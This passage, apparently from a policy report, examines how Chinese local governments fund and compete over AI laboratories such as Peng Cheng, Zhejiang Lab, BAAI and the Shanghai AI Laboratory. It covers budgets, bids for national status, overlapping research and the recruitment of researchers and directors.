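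Governments also judge the two kinds of spending differently. The Shanghai Municipal Government told its state-owned venture investors to look at results across all their investments over a period in *关于本市进一步放权松绑激发科技创新活力的若干意见* (2023), a set of rules for loosening controls on research. A loss on one project should not count against them. Evaluators judge a laboratory with a strategic task on its research performance over several years.

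The money can also come from different budgets. Shenzhen's science bureau relies on the city's general budget, which comes largely from taxes. For a fund to develop major industries, the city plans to inject 1 billion yuan into a city-owned investment group in 2026 from its state capital budget, which draws mainly on the profits and dividends of city-owned companies. Some research money also comes from the state capital budget, which includes up to 50 million yuan a year for five years for basic research on AI that runs on phones and other devices.

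### Shenzhen's 2026 science budget

The Shenzhen bureau plans to spend 10.008 billion yuan in 2026, or about 1.4 billion dollars. Research platforms take more than half of it.

| Use | Million yuan | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Research platforms | 5,308.5 | 53.0% |
| Applied research and development | 2,839.8 | 28.4% |
| Talent programmes | 756.6 | 7.6% |
| Basic research projects | 665.9 | 6.7% |
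| Turning research into products | 141.2 | 1.4% |
| Science prizes | 71.0 | 0.7% |
| Transfers from higher levels of government | 59.6 | 0.6% |
| Administration and other costs | 165.9 | 1.7% |

The 5.3085 billion yuan for platforms covers many recipients besides Peng Cheng, the city's most prominent laboratory. It supports national and provincial laboratories, key laboratories of several ranks, engineering research institutes and a quantum science centre for the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao region. It also pays for city research institutes in information, biology, materials and energy, for sharing large instruments, and for centres that test whether a discovery can become a product. The bureau does not break down the total by recipient, so the figure does not show how much Peng Cheng receives.

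Peng Cheng could receive more than this figure. The laboratory could also get money from the applied research line, which helps pay for national projects that organizations in Shenzhen take on. Guangdong province and the central government may contribute too, and other departments in Shenzhen have far more to spend on science than the bureau. According to the draft city budget, science and technology spending at city level will reach 37.03 billion yuan in 2026, of which the bureau's 10 billion is about 27 per cent. The city's development and reform department separately allocates 50 billion yuan for government construction of all kinds, which could include laboratory buildings.

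Secrecy adds to the uncertainty. The bureau states in a note below its performance targets that it does not publish classified projects, but the published spending lines add up exactly to the published total. Classified work must therefore either fall within one of the broad lines or be funded from outside this budget. Peng Cheng's cyber range could be an example of either.

The note may also refer to something more ordinary. The bureau set targets for 23 projects but listed only 20, and the 816 million yuan missing from the list matches the combined total for the talent programmes and transfers from higher levels of government. Recruitment schemes can be sensitive, so the bureau may be withholding their details. It may equally have left them out because the list is titled "key projects" and it did not count them as such.

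The 12 per cent increase in the bureau's budget is probably larger than the growth in Shenzhen's support for its laboratories. The budget grew by 1.07 billion yuan from the original 2025 figure, but 612 million of this was a new allocation for talent programmes. Without that allocation, the increase would have been about 5 per cent. The bureau describes the allocation as a block from the city's talent money, so some of it may previously have been in another department's budget. Research funds grew by 416 million yuan, but the bureau does not specify how much of this went to platforms.

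### Shanghai's "budget plus negative list"

Chinese institutions usually have to spend public money under approved headings, and may have to ask for permission when an unexpected need arises. Shanghai's "budget plus negative list" method combines a budget based on the institution's tasks with a list of forbidden uses, like the one for the city's national laboratories. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission reported in 2025 that it combined this method with stable support for three to five years. An AI laboratory could use the freedom over spending to hire more engineers or buy more computing time when a research direction starts to work, and the longer commitment should make it easier to recruit people for projects lasting several years.

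The city's 2023 rules reserve the method for new-type R&D institutions with strategic tasks. Privately founded ones get an annual evaluation instead, and the best may receive a subsidy. Strategic institutions registered as public institutions can also approve their own purchases and make decisions about state assets without the usual permission from the department above them. The rules run until April 2028.

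Neither the rules nor the commission's reports list the forbidden items, but Zhejiang's list for research grants suggests what they might be. Zhejiang forbids researchers to charge ordinary office equipment and supplies to certain grants, claim payments for people who did not do the work, or disguise transfers to connected businesses as the cost of materials or testing. These rules are mostly against waste and fraud. A similar list would not restrict a laboratory's scientific choices, apart from the requirement to spend the money on its assigned tasks.

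Only the Shanghai AI Laboratory could be eligible, since the other four laboratories are outside the city. Neither the rules nor the commission's report for 2025 identifies the recipients of this funding. By the end of that year Shanghai had registered 36 new-type R&D institutions. The commission described the work of ten, including one that applies AI to science, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory was not among the ten.

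The laboratory very likely has this freedom anyway, since a city-backed institute for a strategic technology seems to meet the criteria. The commission had already reported giving long-term funding in 2024 to new-type institutions with strategic tasks. If the laboratory is instead one of Shanghai's unnamed national laboratories, it would come under the similar lump-sum arrangement the city has tested for those. Only the length of the city's commitment would then be uncertain, because the commission's figure of three to five years comes from its account of new-type institutions.

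The freedom has conditions. Under the 2023 rules, the city evaluates a strategic institution's performance over the medium and long term, and the results affect its funding, its director's assessment and whether it continues to exist. The commission also sets milestones for new-type institutions in research, application and help for industry, and assigns officers to follow their progress. Shanghai has given up control over individual purchases, but it has a say in the laboratory's goals and reviews its work at the end. This kind of influence is probably more useful to the city government, which knows less about AI than the scientists it funds.

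### Comparing local spending

Shenzhen and Zhejiang report spending under the same official heading, "laboratories and related facilities", which is the closest thing to a common measure. Shanghai's science commission has no such heading in its 2026 budget.

| Government | Period and type of figure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 2026, planned | 5.31 billion yuan | Laboratories and other research platforms that the city's science bureau supports |
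| Zhejiang | 2023, actual | 2.73 billion yuan | Laboratories and related facilities at provincial level, including construction at Zhejiang Lab |
| Shanghai | 2026, planned | 6.26 billion yuan | All city treasury funding for the science commission and its institutions |

Shenzhen's figure, a plan for 2026, is nearly twice Zhejiang's, which records spending in 2023. Zhejiang's figure also excludes any laboratory spending by Hangzhou and its districts, and Shenzhen may pay for much of its laboratory construction through other departments. Both sponsors probably spend billions of yuan a year on laboratories, but the figures are not comparable enough to rank them reliably.

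Zhejiang's accounts contain several totals that could be mistaken for a laboratory budget. The province's finance department also reported 5.2 billion yuan for major science platforms in 2023, but this included a science corridor in western Hangzhou and national research facilities as well as provincial laboratories. Another 2.49 billion yuan went to research in fifteen strategic fields, including cloud computing and AI. These sums may overlap with the 2.73 billion, so adding all three could count some money twice.

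In Shanghai, the science commission's *上海市2026年市级部门预算* (2026) covers the commission and 26 subordinate institutions. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is not one of the 26, but the city's brain science centre is, and the budget lists projects there as small as 1 million yuan. The commission also budgets 1.05 billion yuan for "special basic research" and 1.26 billion for "special technical foundations". Either category could include money for the AI laboratory, but it is impossible to tell from their names. The laboratory may also receive funds from other city departments.

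Beijing is difficult to compare with the others because BAAI and BIGAI each have several public backers, so a figure from any one backer would leave out part of the money. Cheng and Lim cite a Beijing plan for computing infrastructure covering 2024 to 2027. Both institutes could benefit from it without receiving any cash.

### Tighter local finances

Local governments have less room in their budgets than they did when they founded the laboratories. Even Shenzhen, one of the richest cities in China, describes its finances for 2026 as a "tight balance", with uncertain revenue and fast-growing spending demands. The city government expects income from land sales to fall by about 2.5 billion yuan and plans to take 17.6 billion yuan from its budget reserve. Its finances are strained but not in crisis, since it still expects ordinary revenue across the city to grow by 5 per cent.

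Shenzhen's city-level spending on science and technology will rise by 5 per cent, to make up about 17 per cent of all city-level spending, and the city's budget guidelines prioritise national strategic research institutions. Spending on urban services and agriculture will fall, partly because the 2025 figures included one-off items. Shanghai's science commission will receive only 1.6 per cent more from the city treasury in 2026 than in 2025. It attributes the increase mainly to a talent programme, so the rest of its treasury funding will hardly grow.

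So far, the leading laboratories seem more likely to face stricter rules than outright cuts. Shenzhen and Zhejiang are both extending zero-based budgeting, in which departments justify each programme afresh instead of starting from the previous year's amount. Shenzhen will also reduce funding for projects that spend slowly, perform badly, fail an audit or could use equipment the city already has. A laboratory with a delayed building or an underused computing cluster could lose money. A national laboratory with the central leadership's attention is probably safer than a provincial laboratory that has yet to produce much. The provincial laboratory may have to rely more on projects and companies for money.

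Tighter finances could make a sponsor more or less willing to give up a laboratory. A city that has to cut other services might be glad for the central government to take over the salaries and electricity bills, but it might also resist harder because it would struggle to pay for a replacement. Which effect is stronger probably depends on who would fund the laboratory afterwards. The central government would be asking a great deal if it took control and expected the city to keep paying, although Shanghai already pays for national laboratories that it does not fully control.

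The richest sponsors have some financial independence. Shenzhen expects to send 33 billion yuan to the province and the central government in 2026 and to receive about 27 billion in subsidies from higher levels of government, on top of its share of taxes. It can afford its laboratories without central help. Yet the finance ministry decides how much the city may borrow, and has already given it an advance quota of 52.9 billion yuan for 2026. In 2025 Shenzhen's new borrowing went mainly to projects such as railways, hospitals and industrial parks. The central government could therefore put pressure on the city by limiting its borrowing, without cutting the laboratories' budgets.

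A sponsor gets little leverage from money it has already spent, unless it still owns the building or the machines. Its strongest financial threat is to withhold the next year's operating funds. A sponsor that decides its funding annually can make this threat every year. Shanghai has weakened its own threat by promising some institutions support for three to five years.

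## Competition for national status and research projects

Local governments fund laboratories partly in the hope of winning a national title, a national project or a branch of another city's laboratory from the central government. They are rivals if one can win such a prize only at another's expense. Rivalry differs from duplication, in which several laboratories do the same work. Two cities can copy the same American model without caring who finishes first, and two provinces can compete for a title while their laboratories study unrelated things. Laboratories can also specialise, each taking part of a field. Duplication would be a reason to merge the laboratories and specialisation a reason to leave them alone, while rivalry would mainly affect how hard the sponsors resisted a merger.

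### A prize of unknown size

The central government has never announced how many national laboratories it wants. In 2017 the science ministry and two other departments promised only to start them one at a time, as each became ready. Song and colleagues listed 118 large laboratories across China in September 2022, including six in Beijing and Shanghai that already had national rank. Guangdong had two more, bringing the total with national rank to at least eight.

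Many provinces openly sought national status for their laboratories. Hubei's goals for 2025 included one or two national laboratories and two or three branch bases. Henan wanted one national laboratory or a branch of one, and Shandong wanted its laboratories to join the national network. Provinces do compete, but less intensely than if there were a single winner, because a province that fails to win a headquarters can still host part of a national laboratory as a branch base.

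The same list gives "Peng Cheng Laboratory" as the other name of Guangdong's laboratory for cyberspace science and technology, so they are the same body. It also lists Shanghai's three national laboratories as Zhangjiang, Pujiang and Lingang. Pujiang is the Shanghai AI Laboratory's second name, so that laboratory very likely has national status, at least under that name.

### Zhejiang's bid

The Zhejiang Provincial Government opened its bid for a national laboratory in "network information" (网络信息) with a 2017 notice, in which it told its departments, cities and counties to help with policy, construction and resources. Song and colleagues count Zhejiang Lab as the first of the provincial laboratories. Guangdong's laboratory in Shenzhen followed four months later, in much the same field.

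Guangdong was the more successful of the two. The provincial government's *广东省科技创新“十四五”规划*, its science plan for 2021 to 2025, reports that Guangdong had gained its first two national laboratories by 2020. The plan does not name them in that passage, but one is almost certainly Peng Cheng, since Shenzhen now lists it as a national laboratory. The other is probably Guangzhou Laboratory, which works on respiratory disease. In an admissions notice of April 2021, Peng Cheng described itself as a base for the country's strategic scientific forces in network information, using the same four characters as Zhejiang's bid.

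Zhejiang's bid seems to have failed, although neither the province nor the central government appears to have announced a result. Hangzhou Municipal Government reported that in July 2020 the province assigned Zhejiang Lab to found a *provincial* laboratory for intelligent science and technology. Two years later, Song and colleagues still listed Zhejiang Lab among Zhejiang's ten provincial laboratories. That listing is weak evidence by itself, because they also listed Peng Cheng under Guangdong's provincial laboratories. The lack of any announcement is stronger evidence, since a province that had publicly declared this goal would be unlikely to keep quiet about reaching it. Zhejiang Lab may still have gained a smaller place in the national system, for example as a branch base.

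It is harder to show that Zhejiang lost because Shenzhen won, since no public document compares the two bids. Beijing's Zhongguancun National Laboratory, which appears in the 2022 list, also seems to work on networks and their security, so there may have been at least three contenders. In a recruitment text from about 2022, Peng Cheng gave its field as network communications instead of network information. The change may be only in wording, but it would also fit a decision to divide the field between Beijing and Shenzhen. If so, the central government made room for two laboratories and still did not choose Zhejiang.

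Shenzhen also had an advantage because Huawei and ZTE were based there. A central government worried about communications networks had good reason to prefer it to Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city, regardless of how the two provinces promoted their bids.

### Zhejiang Lab finds another mission

Zhejiang Lab's early programme was broad. *New Zhejiang Lab research centers to boost AI development*, published by China Services Info in September 2018, described new centres for AI models, search engines and online security, radar chips and medical data. In 2020 the lab had to found a provincial laboratory covering sensing, networks, computing, big data and blockchain.

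By 2022 the laboratory had a clearer theme, which it called "intelligent computing". Zhejiang's Party newspaper, 浙江日报 (2022), reported that the laboratory had started building an operating system named Zhijiang Yaoguang in October 2021. Different kinds of computing cluster use different chips and instructions, so researchers often have to rewrite software to move it between them. Yaoguang was meant to connect the clusters and send each task to suitable machines, losing less than 10 per cent of their combined power. Five research platforms ran on it, for astronomy, drug discovery, crop breeding, materials and genetics. The astronomy platform searched data from FAST, China's giant radio telescope, and helped the laboratory's scientists find a persistently active source of fast radio bursts.

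The laboratory still worked in a broad range of fields. At the same event it presented an instrument for measuring extremely weak forces and a machine that carves chip structures with lasers. Its joint grant programme with the China Computer Federation covered intelligent networks, cryptography, acoustics and two-legged robots as well as AI for science (CCF, 2022).

In July 2023, the provincial government put Wang Jian in charge of the laboratory's 2,200 employees, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhejiang Appoints Alibaba Cloud's Founder as Director*. The laboratory's first director, Zhu Shiqiang, had come from Zhejiang University, one of its two founding partners, and Wang came from the other, Alibaba. Wang's background in cloud computing suited the laboratory's new mission, which was set before he arrived. He has since extended that mission into space. GMT8 Press' *Wang Jian* (2025)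 reports that he announced plans to deploy more than fifty computing satellites in 2025 for a network called the Three-Body Computing Constellation.

The failed bid may have pushed Zhejiang Lab toward computing, and the timing fits, but the laboratory might well have moved this way even with a national title. Future network computing was already first among its research directions in 2017, and AI for science became fashionable worldwide after DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020. The laboratory has also taken on national work without the title, forming the national working group on standards for intelligent computing in June 2023.

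### The promotion tournament

The best-known explanation for this competition is the promotion tournament, a theory most closely associated with the Peking University economist Zhou Li'an. It borrows from Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen, who showed in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981) that a firm can motivate managers by promoting the best performer, even if it cannot measure their effort directly. Zhou's *晋升博弈中政府官员的激励与合作* (2004) applied the idea to Chinese officials. The central leadership compares similar regions and promotes the leaders of those that do well. For decades, it judged them mostly by economic growth.

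Zhou wanted to explain why local governments protected their own markets and built the same factories as their neighbours. In his model, two officials compete for one post. Each official's measured result depends on his own effort $a$, on some spillover $r$ from his rival's effort, and on luck:

$$y_1 = a_1 + r a_2 + \varepsilon_1, \qquad y_2 = a_2 + r a_1 + \varepsilon_2$$

The official with the higher $y$ gets the post. Subtracting one result from the other leaves $(1-r)(a_1-a_2)$ plus luck, so effort that helps both officials equally does nothing for either one's chances. When the two are evenly matched, each works until

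$$(1-r)\, f(0)\,(V-v) = C'(a)$$

Here $V$ and $v$ are the values of winning and losing, $f(0)$ is how much a small lead improves the odds of winning, and $C'(a)$ is the cost of a little more effort. Officials put less effort into a project that also benefits the rival ($r > 0$) and more into one that hurts the rival ($r < 0$).

The theory predicts that ambitious officials will neglect open basic research. Such research has an $r$ close to one, because a company in Hangzhou can use a model that BAAI releases just as easily as a company in Beijing can. It also takes a long time to pay off, while a mayor's term is five years and many leave sooner. Officials should be much keener on a national title, which a rival may then be unable to get, or on a new campus that they can open before they leave. A simple growth tournament can therefore explain the launch ceremonies and the race for national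 status, but not why a city would pay scientists for a decade of work with uncertain results.

The theory is more plausible if the central leadership rewards research itself. Provinces do set measurable research targets. Guangdong planned to raise R&D spending from 3.14 to 3.5 per cent of its economy between 2020 and 2025, and to double basic research's share of that spending to 10 per cent. It also boasted that it had ranked first in China for regional innovation every year since 2017. Such targets give officials a reason to fund research early, but they mostly measure money, patents and laboratories, so an official could meet them even if the research led to no important discovery.

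The evidence that growth wins promotion is mixed, and it is weakest for the officials most relevant here. Li Hongbin and Zhou's *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005) studied top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995. Leaders with faster growth were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their jobs, and average growth over a leader's tenure mattered more than growth in a single year. *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012), by Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Liu Mingxing, found no such reward for growth in rankings within the Party's Central Committee from 1982 to 2002. Education, ties to senior leaders and the ability to collect revenue helped instead.

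Later work partly reconciles these results. Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim (2015) found in *Political Selection in China* that growth helped provincial leaders who already had connections at the top. *Does Performance Matter?* (2018), by Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan, found that economic performance mattered more in promoting lower-level officials than provincial ones. The laboratories' sponsors are provinces and very large cities. In 2013 the Party's personnel department told assessors to stop ranking officials by growth alone, so studies of earlier decades may no longer describe the contest well.

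Both governors in the contest over network laboratories joined the Politburo, the Party's group of about two dozen top leaders, in October 2022. Yuan Jiajun governed Zhejiang when it made its bid, and Ma Xingrui governed Guangdong when it launched the laboratory that became Peng Cheng. Two careers are too few to test a theory about promotion, but there is no sign that losing the laboratory harmed Yuan's. Both men had also been senior managers in China's space programme, which may explain their enthusiasm for large state research projects better than hopes of promotion do.

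### Where the laboratories' projects overlap

If local rivalry shaped the research, each sponsor would have wanted its own version of whatever was prestigious at the time. The laboratories' main projects since 2020 only partly fit this pattern.

| Laboratory | Language models | Computing systems | AI for science | Embodied AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAAI | Wudao, Aquila | Software for mixed chips | – | RoboBrain |
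| Shanghai AI Laboratory | InternLM | Software for mixed chips | Intern-S1 | Intern-Robotics |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | PanGu-α, with Huawei | Cloud Brain, national computing network | – | – |
| Zhejiang Lab | GeoGPT, for earth science | Yaoguang, computing satellites | Five science platforms | Research on two-legged robots |
| BIGAI | – | – | – | Tong Tong, a simulated child |

A dash means that the laboratory has no project in the field as prominent as the others listed, though it may have smaller ones.

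The state laboratories duplicated each other's work most clearly in language models. In April 2021 Peng Cheng and Huawei presented PanGu-α, a Chinese-language model with up to 200 billion parameters, and BAAI followed in June with the much larger Wudao 2.0. In June 2023 BAAI released Aquila and the Shanghai AI Laboratory announced InternLM. By then Baidu and Alibaba had chatbots, so the state laboratories were also duplicating private companies' work. The projects did differ, though. Peng Cheng and Huawei trained PanGu-α on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend processors, which made it an early test of whether Chinese chips could train a large model.

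The duplication has since become less direct. The Shanghai AI Laboratory built Intern-S1, its 2025 model for scientific work, on Alibaba's open Qwen3 model. Zhejiang Lab likewise adapted other organizations' open models to make GeoGPT. This is a sensible division of labour, since companies can fund the development of general models and a laboratory can add scientific data and expertise. But it also took the Shanghai laboratory into AI for science, where Zhejiang Lab had been working for several years.

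Peng Cheng has the most distinct role in computing because it is linking machines across the country as well as building its own. China Daily (2024) reported that Peng Cheng and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology had founded the Hong Kong hub of the national computing power network in December 2023. In April 2025 China Telecom's cloud business opened a joint laboratory with Peng Cheng to work on such networks. Peng Cheng also does communications research that the other four laboratories do not emphasize. Peking University (2026) described a *Nature* paper from a joint doctoral student on a system, intended for 6G, that carries very fast signals across both optical fibre and wireless links.

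Zhejiang Lab's Yaoguang overlaps with this work, because both laboratories want users to be able to use computers in different places as if they were one machine. BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have each developed software to help AI models run on chips from different manufacturers. Some of this duplication is probably wasteful, since a common software layer is most useful when everyone adopts the same one. Zhejiang's satellites, however, have no equivalent at the other four laboratories.

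Nearly all the laboratories have taken up embodied AI. BIGAI was early to the field. Tong Tong, the simulated child it presented in 2024, learns by acting in a virtual home, in keeping with Zhu Songchun's approach to AGI. BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory came to embodied AI from large models. BAAI's founder, Huang Tiejun, regards embodied models as one of three routes to AGI, alongside large models trained on data and brain emulation. Peng Cheng's director, Gao Wen, has co-written a survey of the subject.

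City governments are clearly competing for this industry. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *China’s Embodied AI*, set out a timeline of official plans:

- In May 2023 Beijing named embodied intelligence among the new paths to general AI that it would support.
- In November 2023 a humanoid robot centre opened in Beijing, and it gained joint national and local status the following October.
- In April 2024 Haidian District, home to BAAI and BIGAI, published a three-year plan, and in February 2025 it opened an industrial park for the field.
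- Also in February 2025, Beijing set a goal of some 10,000 robots in use and an industry worth 100 billion yuan.
- In August 2025 Shanghai published a plan through 2028 for technical breakthroughs, a local cluster of companies and world-leading products.

About ten provinces and cities included robots or embodied intelligence in their annual work reports for 2025. Provinces usually deliver these reports in January or February, before the premier's national report in March, which first mentioned embodied intelligence in 2025. Local governments were therefore not just copying the premier, although they may well have known what his report would contain. Shanghai also has a humanoid robot centre with joint national and local status, so the central government has again recognised more than one competitor.

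The tournament theory fits this case better than it fits basic research, because robots are expected to bring factories, jobs and tax revenue within a few years, but it still does little to explain why the laboratories' research overlaps. American companies with no local sponsor also rushed into language models and then robots, and scientists everywhere tend to adopt methods that have just succeeded. Local rivalry probably increases the number of competing projects, but scientific fashion seems to have more influence on what they study. Each laboratory's most distinctive work reflects either its founder's ideas, as at BIGAI, or the strengths of local partners, as at Peng Cheng.

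### The spread of provincial laboratories

Duplication is more likely among laboratories below the five main ones, because so many provinces have copied the model. Guangdong and Zhejiang each had ten provincial laboratories by September 2022. Guangdong's laboratories had sites in sixteen cities, and the province deliberately placed later ones in its poorer east and north-west. Zhejiang put four in Hangzhou and then others in cities such as Ningbo, Wenzhou and Zhoushan. Both provinces did this partly to spread research and industry more evenly, which has little to do with competing against other provinces.

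Many of these laboratories study AI. Guangdong already had Peng Cheng when it founded Pazhou Lab in Guangzhou in April 2020. South China University of Technology's *Guangdong Artificial Intelligence and Digital Economy Laboratory (Guangzhou)* (2025) lists the laboratory's subjects as AI theory and algorithms, AI platforms and computing infrastructure, and applications in the digital economy. Peking and Tsinghua universities are partners in both Guangdong laboratories. In Hangzhou, Alibaba helped found Zhejiang Lab and then took charge of developing a separate provincial laboratory for data science. The Hunan provincial government announced in July 2022 that its Xiangjiang Laboratory would have centres for computing power, algorithms and data, and would study new forms of intelligent computing.

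Governments appear to have competed partly through the sums they announced. Song and colleagues collected planned public funding from official websites, including 10 billion yuan over five years for Zhejiang Lab and a total of 13.5 billion for Peng Cheng. Five-year plans for eight of Zhejiang's laboratories totaled 64.8 billion yuan, or about 13 billion a year. The provincial treasury spent 2.73 billion on all laboratories and related facilities in 2023. Cities may have paid much of the difference, but such a large gap suggests that some of the announced money arrived late or not at all.

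Chinese researchers have said little about whether the laboratories duplicate each other's work. Zhou's 2004 article dealt with duplicate investment in industry, and its argument applies to laboratories only by analogy. Song and colleagues described the spread of provincial laboratories warmly, as a hundred flowers blooming. They criticised weak national guidance and poor sharing, which make duplication more likely, but they did not measure overlap. Their funding came from a Hubei project on that province's research platforms, which may have made them more interested in how to build laboratories well than in whether China had too many. Bao, Ling and Li, who all work at Communist Party schools in Zhejiang, praised the province's laboratories for turning research into products in *新型研发机构促进成果转化的实践探索* (2024).

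Central leaders have warned localities about rushing into the same industries. In its 2025 call for new provincial key laboratories, a separate category of much smaller labs, Guangdong required each applicant's main research to differ from that of existing key laboratories. A province can enforce such a rule only within its own borders, so Guangdong cannot stop Hunan from founding an AI laboratory.

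### Parallel research as a hedge

Some duplication may be worth paying for. The economist Richard Nelson made the classic case for this in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961). Early in a project, nobody can tell which design will work best, and estimates of cost and performance are often badly wrong. If the early work is cheap and informative, it makes sense to start several designs, compare the results and put most of the money into the best one. The American atomic bomb project did this when it pursued several ways of enriching uranium and also produced plutonium.

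The benefit of parallel projects depends on how different they are. If five independent methods each have a one-in-five chance of success, the chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67 per cent. If five laboratories all use the same method, a basic flaw in it would make them all fail, so the chance can stay at 20 per cent. Copies give some protection against bad management or an unlucky engineering choice, so the value of similar projects lies somewhere in between.

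By this standard, Beijing's support for both BAAI and BIGAI is a good hedge, because their methods really differ and BIGAI's needs far less computing power than training the largest language models. Aquila and InternLM are a weaker example, since both teams were building the same general kind of model while companies were doing so with more money. The high cost of training runs also undermines one of Nelson's main conditions, that the early stage is cheap.

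Nelson's argument also depends on someone eventually comparing the results and ending funding for the weaker projects. The evaluations that Song and colleagues proposed could provide the comparison, but the local governments that would have to act on them often founded the laboratories themselves. A mayor who closes a laboratory gives up the chance of a national title and admits that the city backed the wrong project. Local sponsors are therefore good at starting parallel projects, but they probably keep funding weak ones for too long.

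## Competition for researchers

A city that wins a national title for its laboratory still has to staff it. According to Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, Chinese governments plan for researchers, subsidise them and steer them towards particular places, and provinces and cities compete to attract them. Yu also reports that half of the world's top AI researchers in 2025 were born in China. Many of them work abroad, so a Chinese city can recruit without taking anyone from another Chinese city.

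### What sponsors can offer

| Offer | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Salary | The laboratory, within a budget that its sponsor largely funds |
| Personal subsidies | The city or province |
| Housing | Mainly the city or district |
| Residence permits and school places | The city, usually after the employer applies |
| Computing power | The laboratory if it has its own cluster, otherwise the city or a company |
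| Student places | Universities, under quotas from the education ministry |
| Freedom to form companies | The laboratory or university that employs the researcher |

Shanghai's best offer besides cash is probably local household registration (*hukou*), which the city grants sparingly and which ties access to many public services to one place. Under the Shanghai education commission's 2026 notice on graduate employment, an employer applies to bring in a new graduate from outside the city, and city bodies decide. They give priority to AI, chips and biomedicine, and to key posts in major national or municipal science projects. An AI laboratory with such a project should benefit from both priorities, but local AI companies can apply too.

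Student places are harder for a city to provide, since most laboratories cannot award degrees and need a university partner. Some cities without a leading AI university have partnered with one in Shanghai. The government of Ningbo, in Zhejiang, founded an AI institute with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and the university's admissions notice for Ningbo lists 22 master's places there for 2026. Its notice for Suzhou, in Jiangsu, lists another 20 at a similar institute, where the mayor and the university's president jointly chair the council. The numbers are small, but the institutes bring young engineers to both cities and give the university's students industrial projects to work on.

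Freedom to start a company can matter more to an ambitious researcher than a subsidy. Sun Tianxiang, a main developer of the early Chinese chatbot MOSS, became an assistant professor at the Shanghai Innovation Institute in March 2025 and started a company alongside the job. Ren and Wang (2026) report in *科研作底色 创业焕光彩* that the company had raised tens of millions of dollars within a year. An employer would struggle to hire people like Sun if it forbade them to start companies, but if it lets them, it may soon have only part of their attention.

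### Shenzhen's talent budget

For 2026, Shenzhen's science bureau has set aside 611.91 million yuan, about 86 million dollars, to recruit senior teams and train young researchers. Another 144.67 million yuan, about 20 million dollars, is for subsidies to people the city has recognised as senior talent. AI researchers compete with biologists and materials scientists for both sums, which the bureau does not divide by field or employer.

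Under Shenzhen's older Peacock Plan, which the city created to attract people from abroad, the lowest grade of recognised talent received 1.6 million yuan over five years, or 320,000 a year. At that rate, the 144.67 million yuan in subsidies would cover about 450 people across all fields for a year. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the current terms may differ and people in higher grades would receive more.

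The bureau also supports researchers through other parts of its budget. Its basic research grants are partly for promising scientists under 45, and its applied research funding helps young people from around the world start companies in Shenzhen. The 19.7 million yuan for home purchases is for the bureau's own staff. The bureau promises to negotiate terms individually with top scientists but does not specify an amount.

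Laboratory payrolls probably provide more money for recruitment than any of these schemes. The bureau's budget for research platforms is seven times the two talent lines combined, and some of it must go to salaries. A city can therefore compete hard for AI researchers while spending little on designated talent programmes.

### Shanghai Innovation Institute

Shanghai also trains its own researchers at the Shanghai Innovation Institute, which the city and the Ministry of Education opened in September 2024. According to Fan, in *How Shanghai is pairing policy and clustering to scale artificial intelligence*, the institute admits only doctoral students and gives each of them two mentors to connect their research with industry. By July 2026 some students had a group of mentors for a project, according to Jin (2026) in *博士不看论文KPI却手握顶级offer*. Students can choose their own topics, and the institute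 does not judge them by how many papers they publish.

The institute selects students through camps in which they work on practical projects. China Daily reported that the first five camps drew more than 3,300 applicants, of whom the institute chose over 800, or about one in four. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai Innovation Institute draws 800 doctoral students in first year* (2025) roughly confirms the number chosen, giving "nearly 800" students in 45 disciplines, but does not include the number of applicants. The applicant figure therefore comes from press reports, which may all be based on information from the institute.

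The figure of 800 almost certainly includes people whom the institute had selected but who had not yet started. In July 2026 Xinhua put current enrolment at about 520, with another 200 to 300 due in September, for a total of 720 to 820. City News Service had earlier described the group as "doctoral students and candidates".

Zhuang reports in *Shanghai tests new model to train AI scientist-entrepreneurs* that 31 universities take part and that graduates receive degrees from their home universities, plus a certificate from the institute. The partners include Zhejiang University in Hangzhou and the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei, so Shanghai can bring in doctoral students from rival provinces while their own universities still count them as graduates. Because the education ministry controls doctoral quotas, a city could hardly arrange this alone, which may be why the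 ministry is a founder.

Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, visited the institute in September 2025 and told it to sort out how it cooperates with universities and to explore hiring people jointly with them, according to Xinmin Evening News (2025). He also wanted it to recruit young scientists more actively.

Several of its known recruits already worked in Shanghai. Ying Tianlei, a professor of medicine at Fudan University, became a full-time mentor in September 2025 and is using AI to design antibodies. Cai Panpan, a full-time mentor who works on robot models, is also an associate professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Luo Jianlan came from outside the city and had worked at Google X and DeepMind. Xinmin Evening News reported that he saw advantages in China's supply chains and large-scale use of robots, and thought a national-level institute could turn research prototypes into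 standard systems. He set up a joint laboratory with the Shanghai robot maker AgiBot, which shares real-world data and computing power.

The institute can also offer researchers a computing cluster on the order of 10,000 petaflops. That is about ten times the target that Peng Cheng and Huawei announced for Cloud Brain II in 2020, though such figures are hard to compare because they depend on the precision of the calculations. The institute's funding is partly private. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission reported that companies had given or pledged support worth 500 million yuan. It also reported that the institute had 81 full-time mentors.

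### Where the laboratories' directors came from

Directors' careers are easier to trace than those of ordinary researchers. The table covers eight people who have led the five main laboratories.

| Director | Laboratory and year | Main post before |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu Shiqiang | Zhejiang Lab, 2017 | Zhejiang University, Hangzhou |
| Gao Wen | Peng Cheng, 2018 | Peking University, Beijing |
| Huang Tiejun | BAAI, 2018 | Peking University, Beijing |
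| Zhu Songchun | BIGAI, 2020 | University of California, Los Angeles |
| Tang Xiaoou | Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2020 | Chinese University of Hong Kong; founder of SenseTime |
| Wang Jian | Zhejiang Lab, 2023 | Alibaba, Hangzhou |
| Wang Zhongyuan | BAAI, 2024 | Kuaishou, a video company in Beijing |
| Zhou Bowen | Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2024 | Tsinghua University and his own start-up, Beijing |

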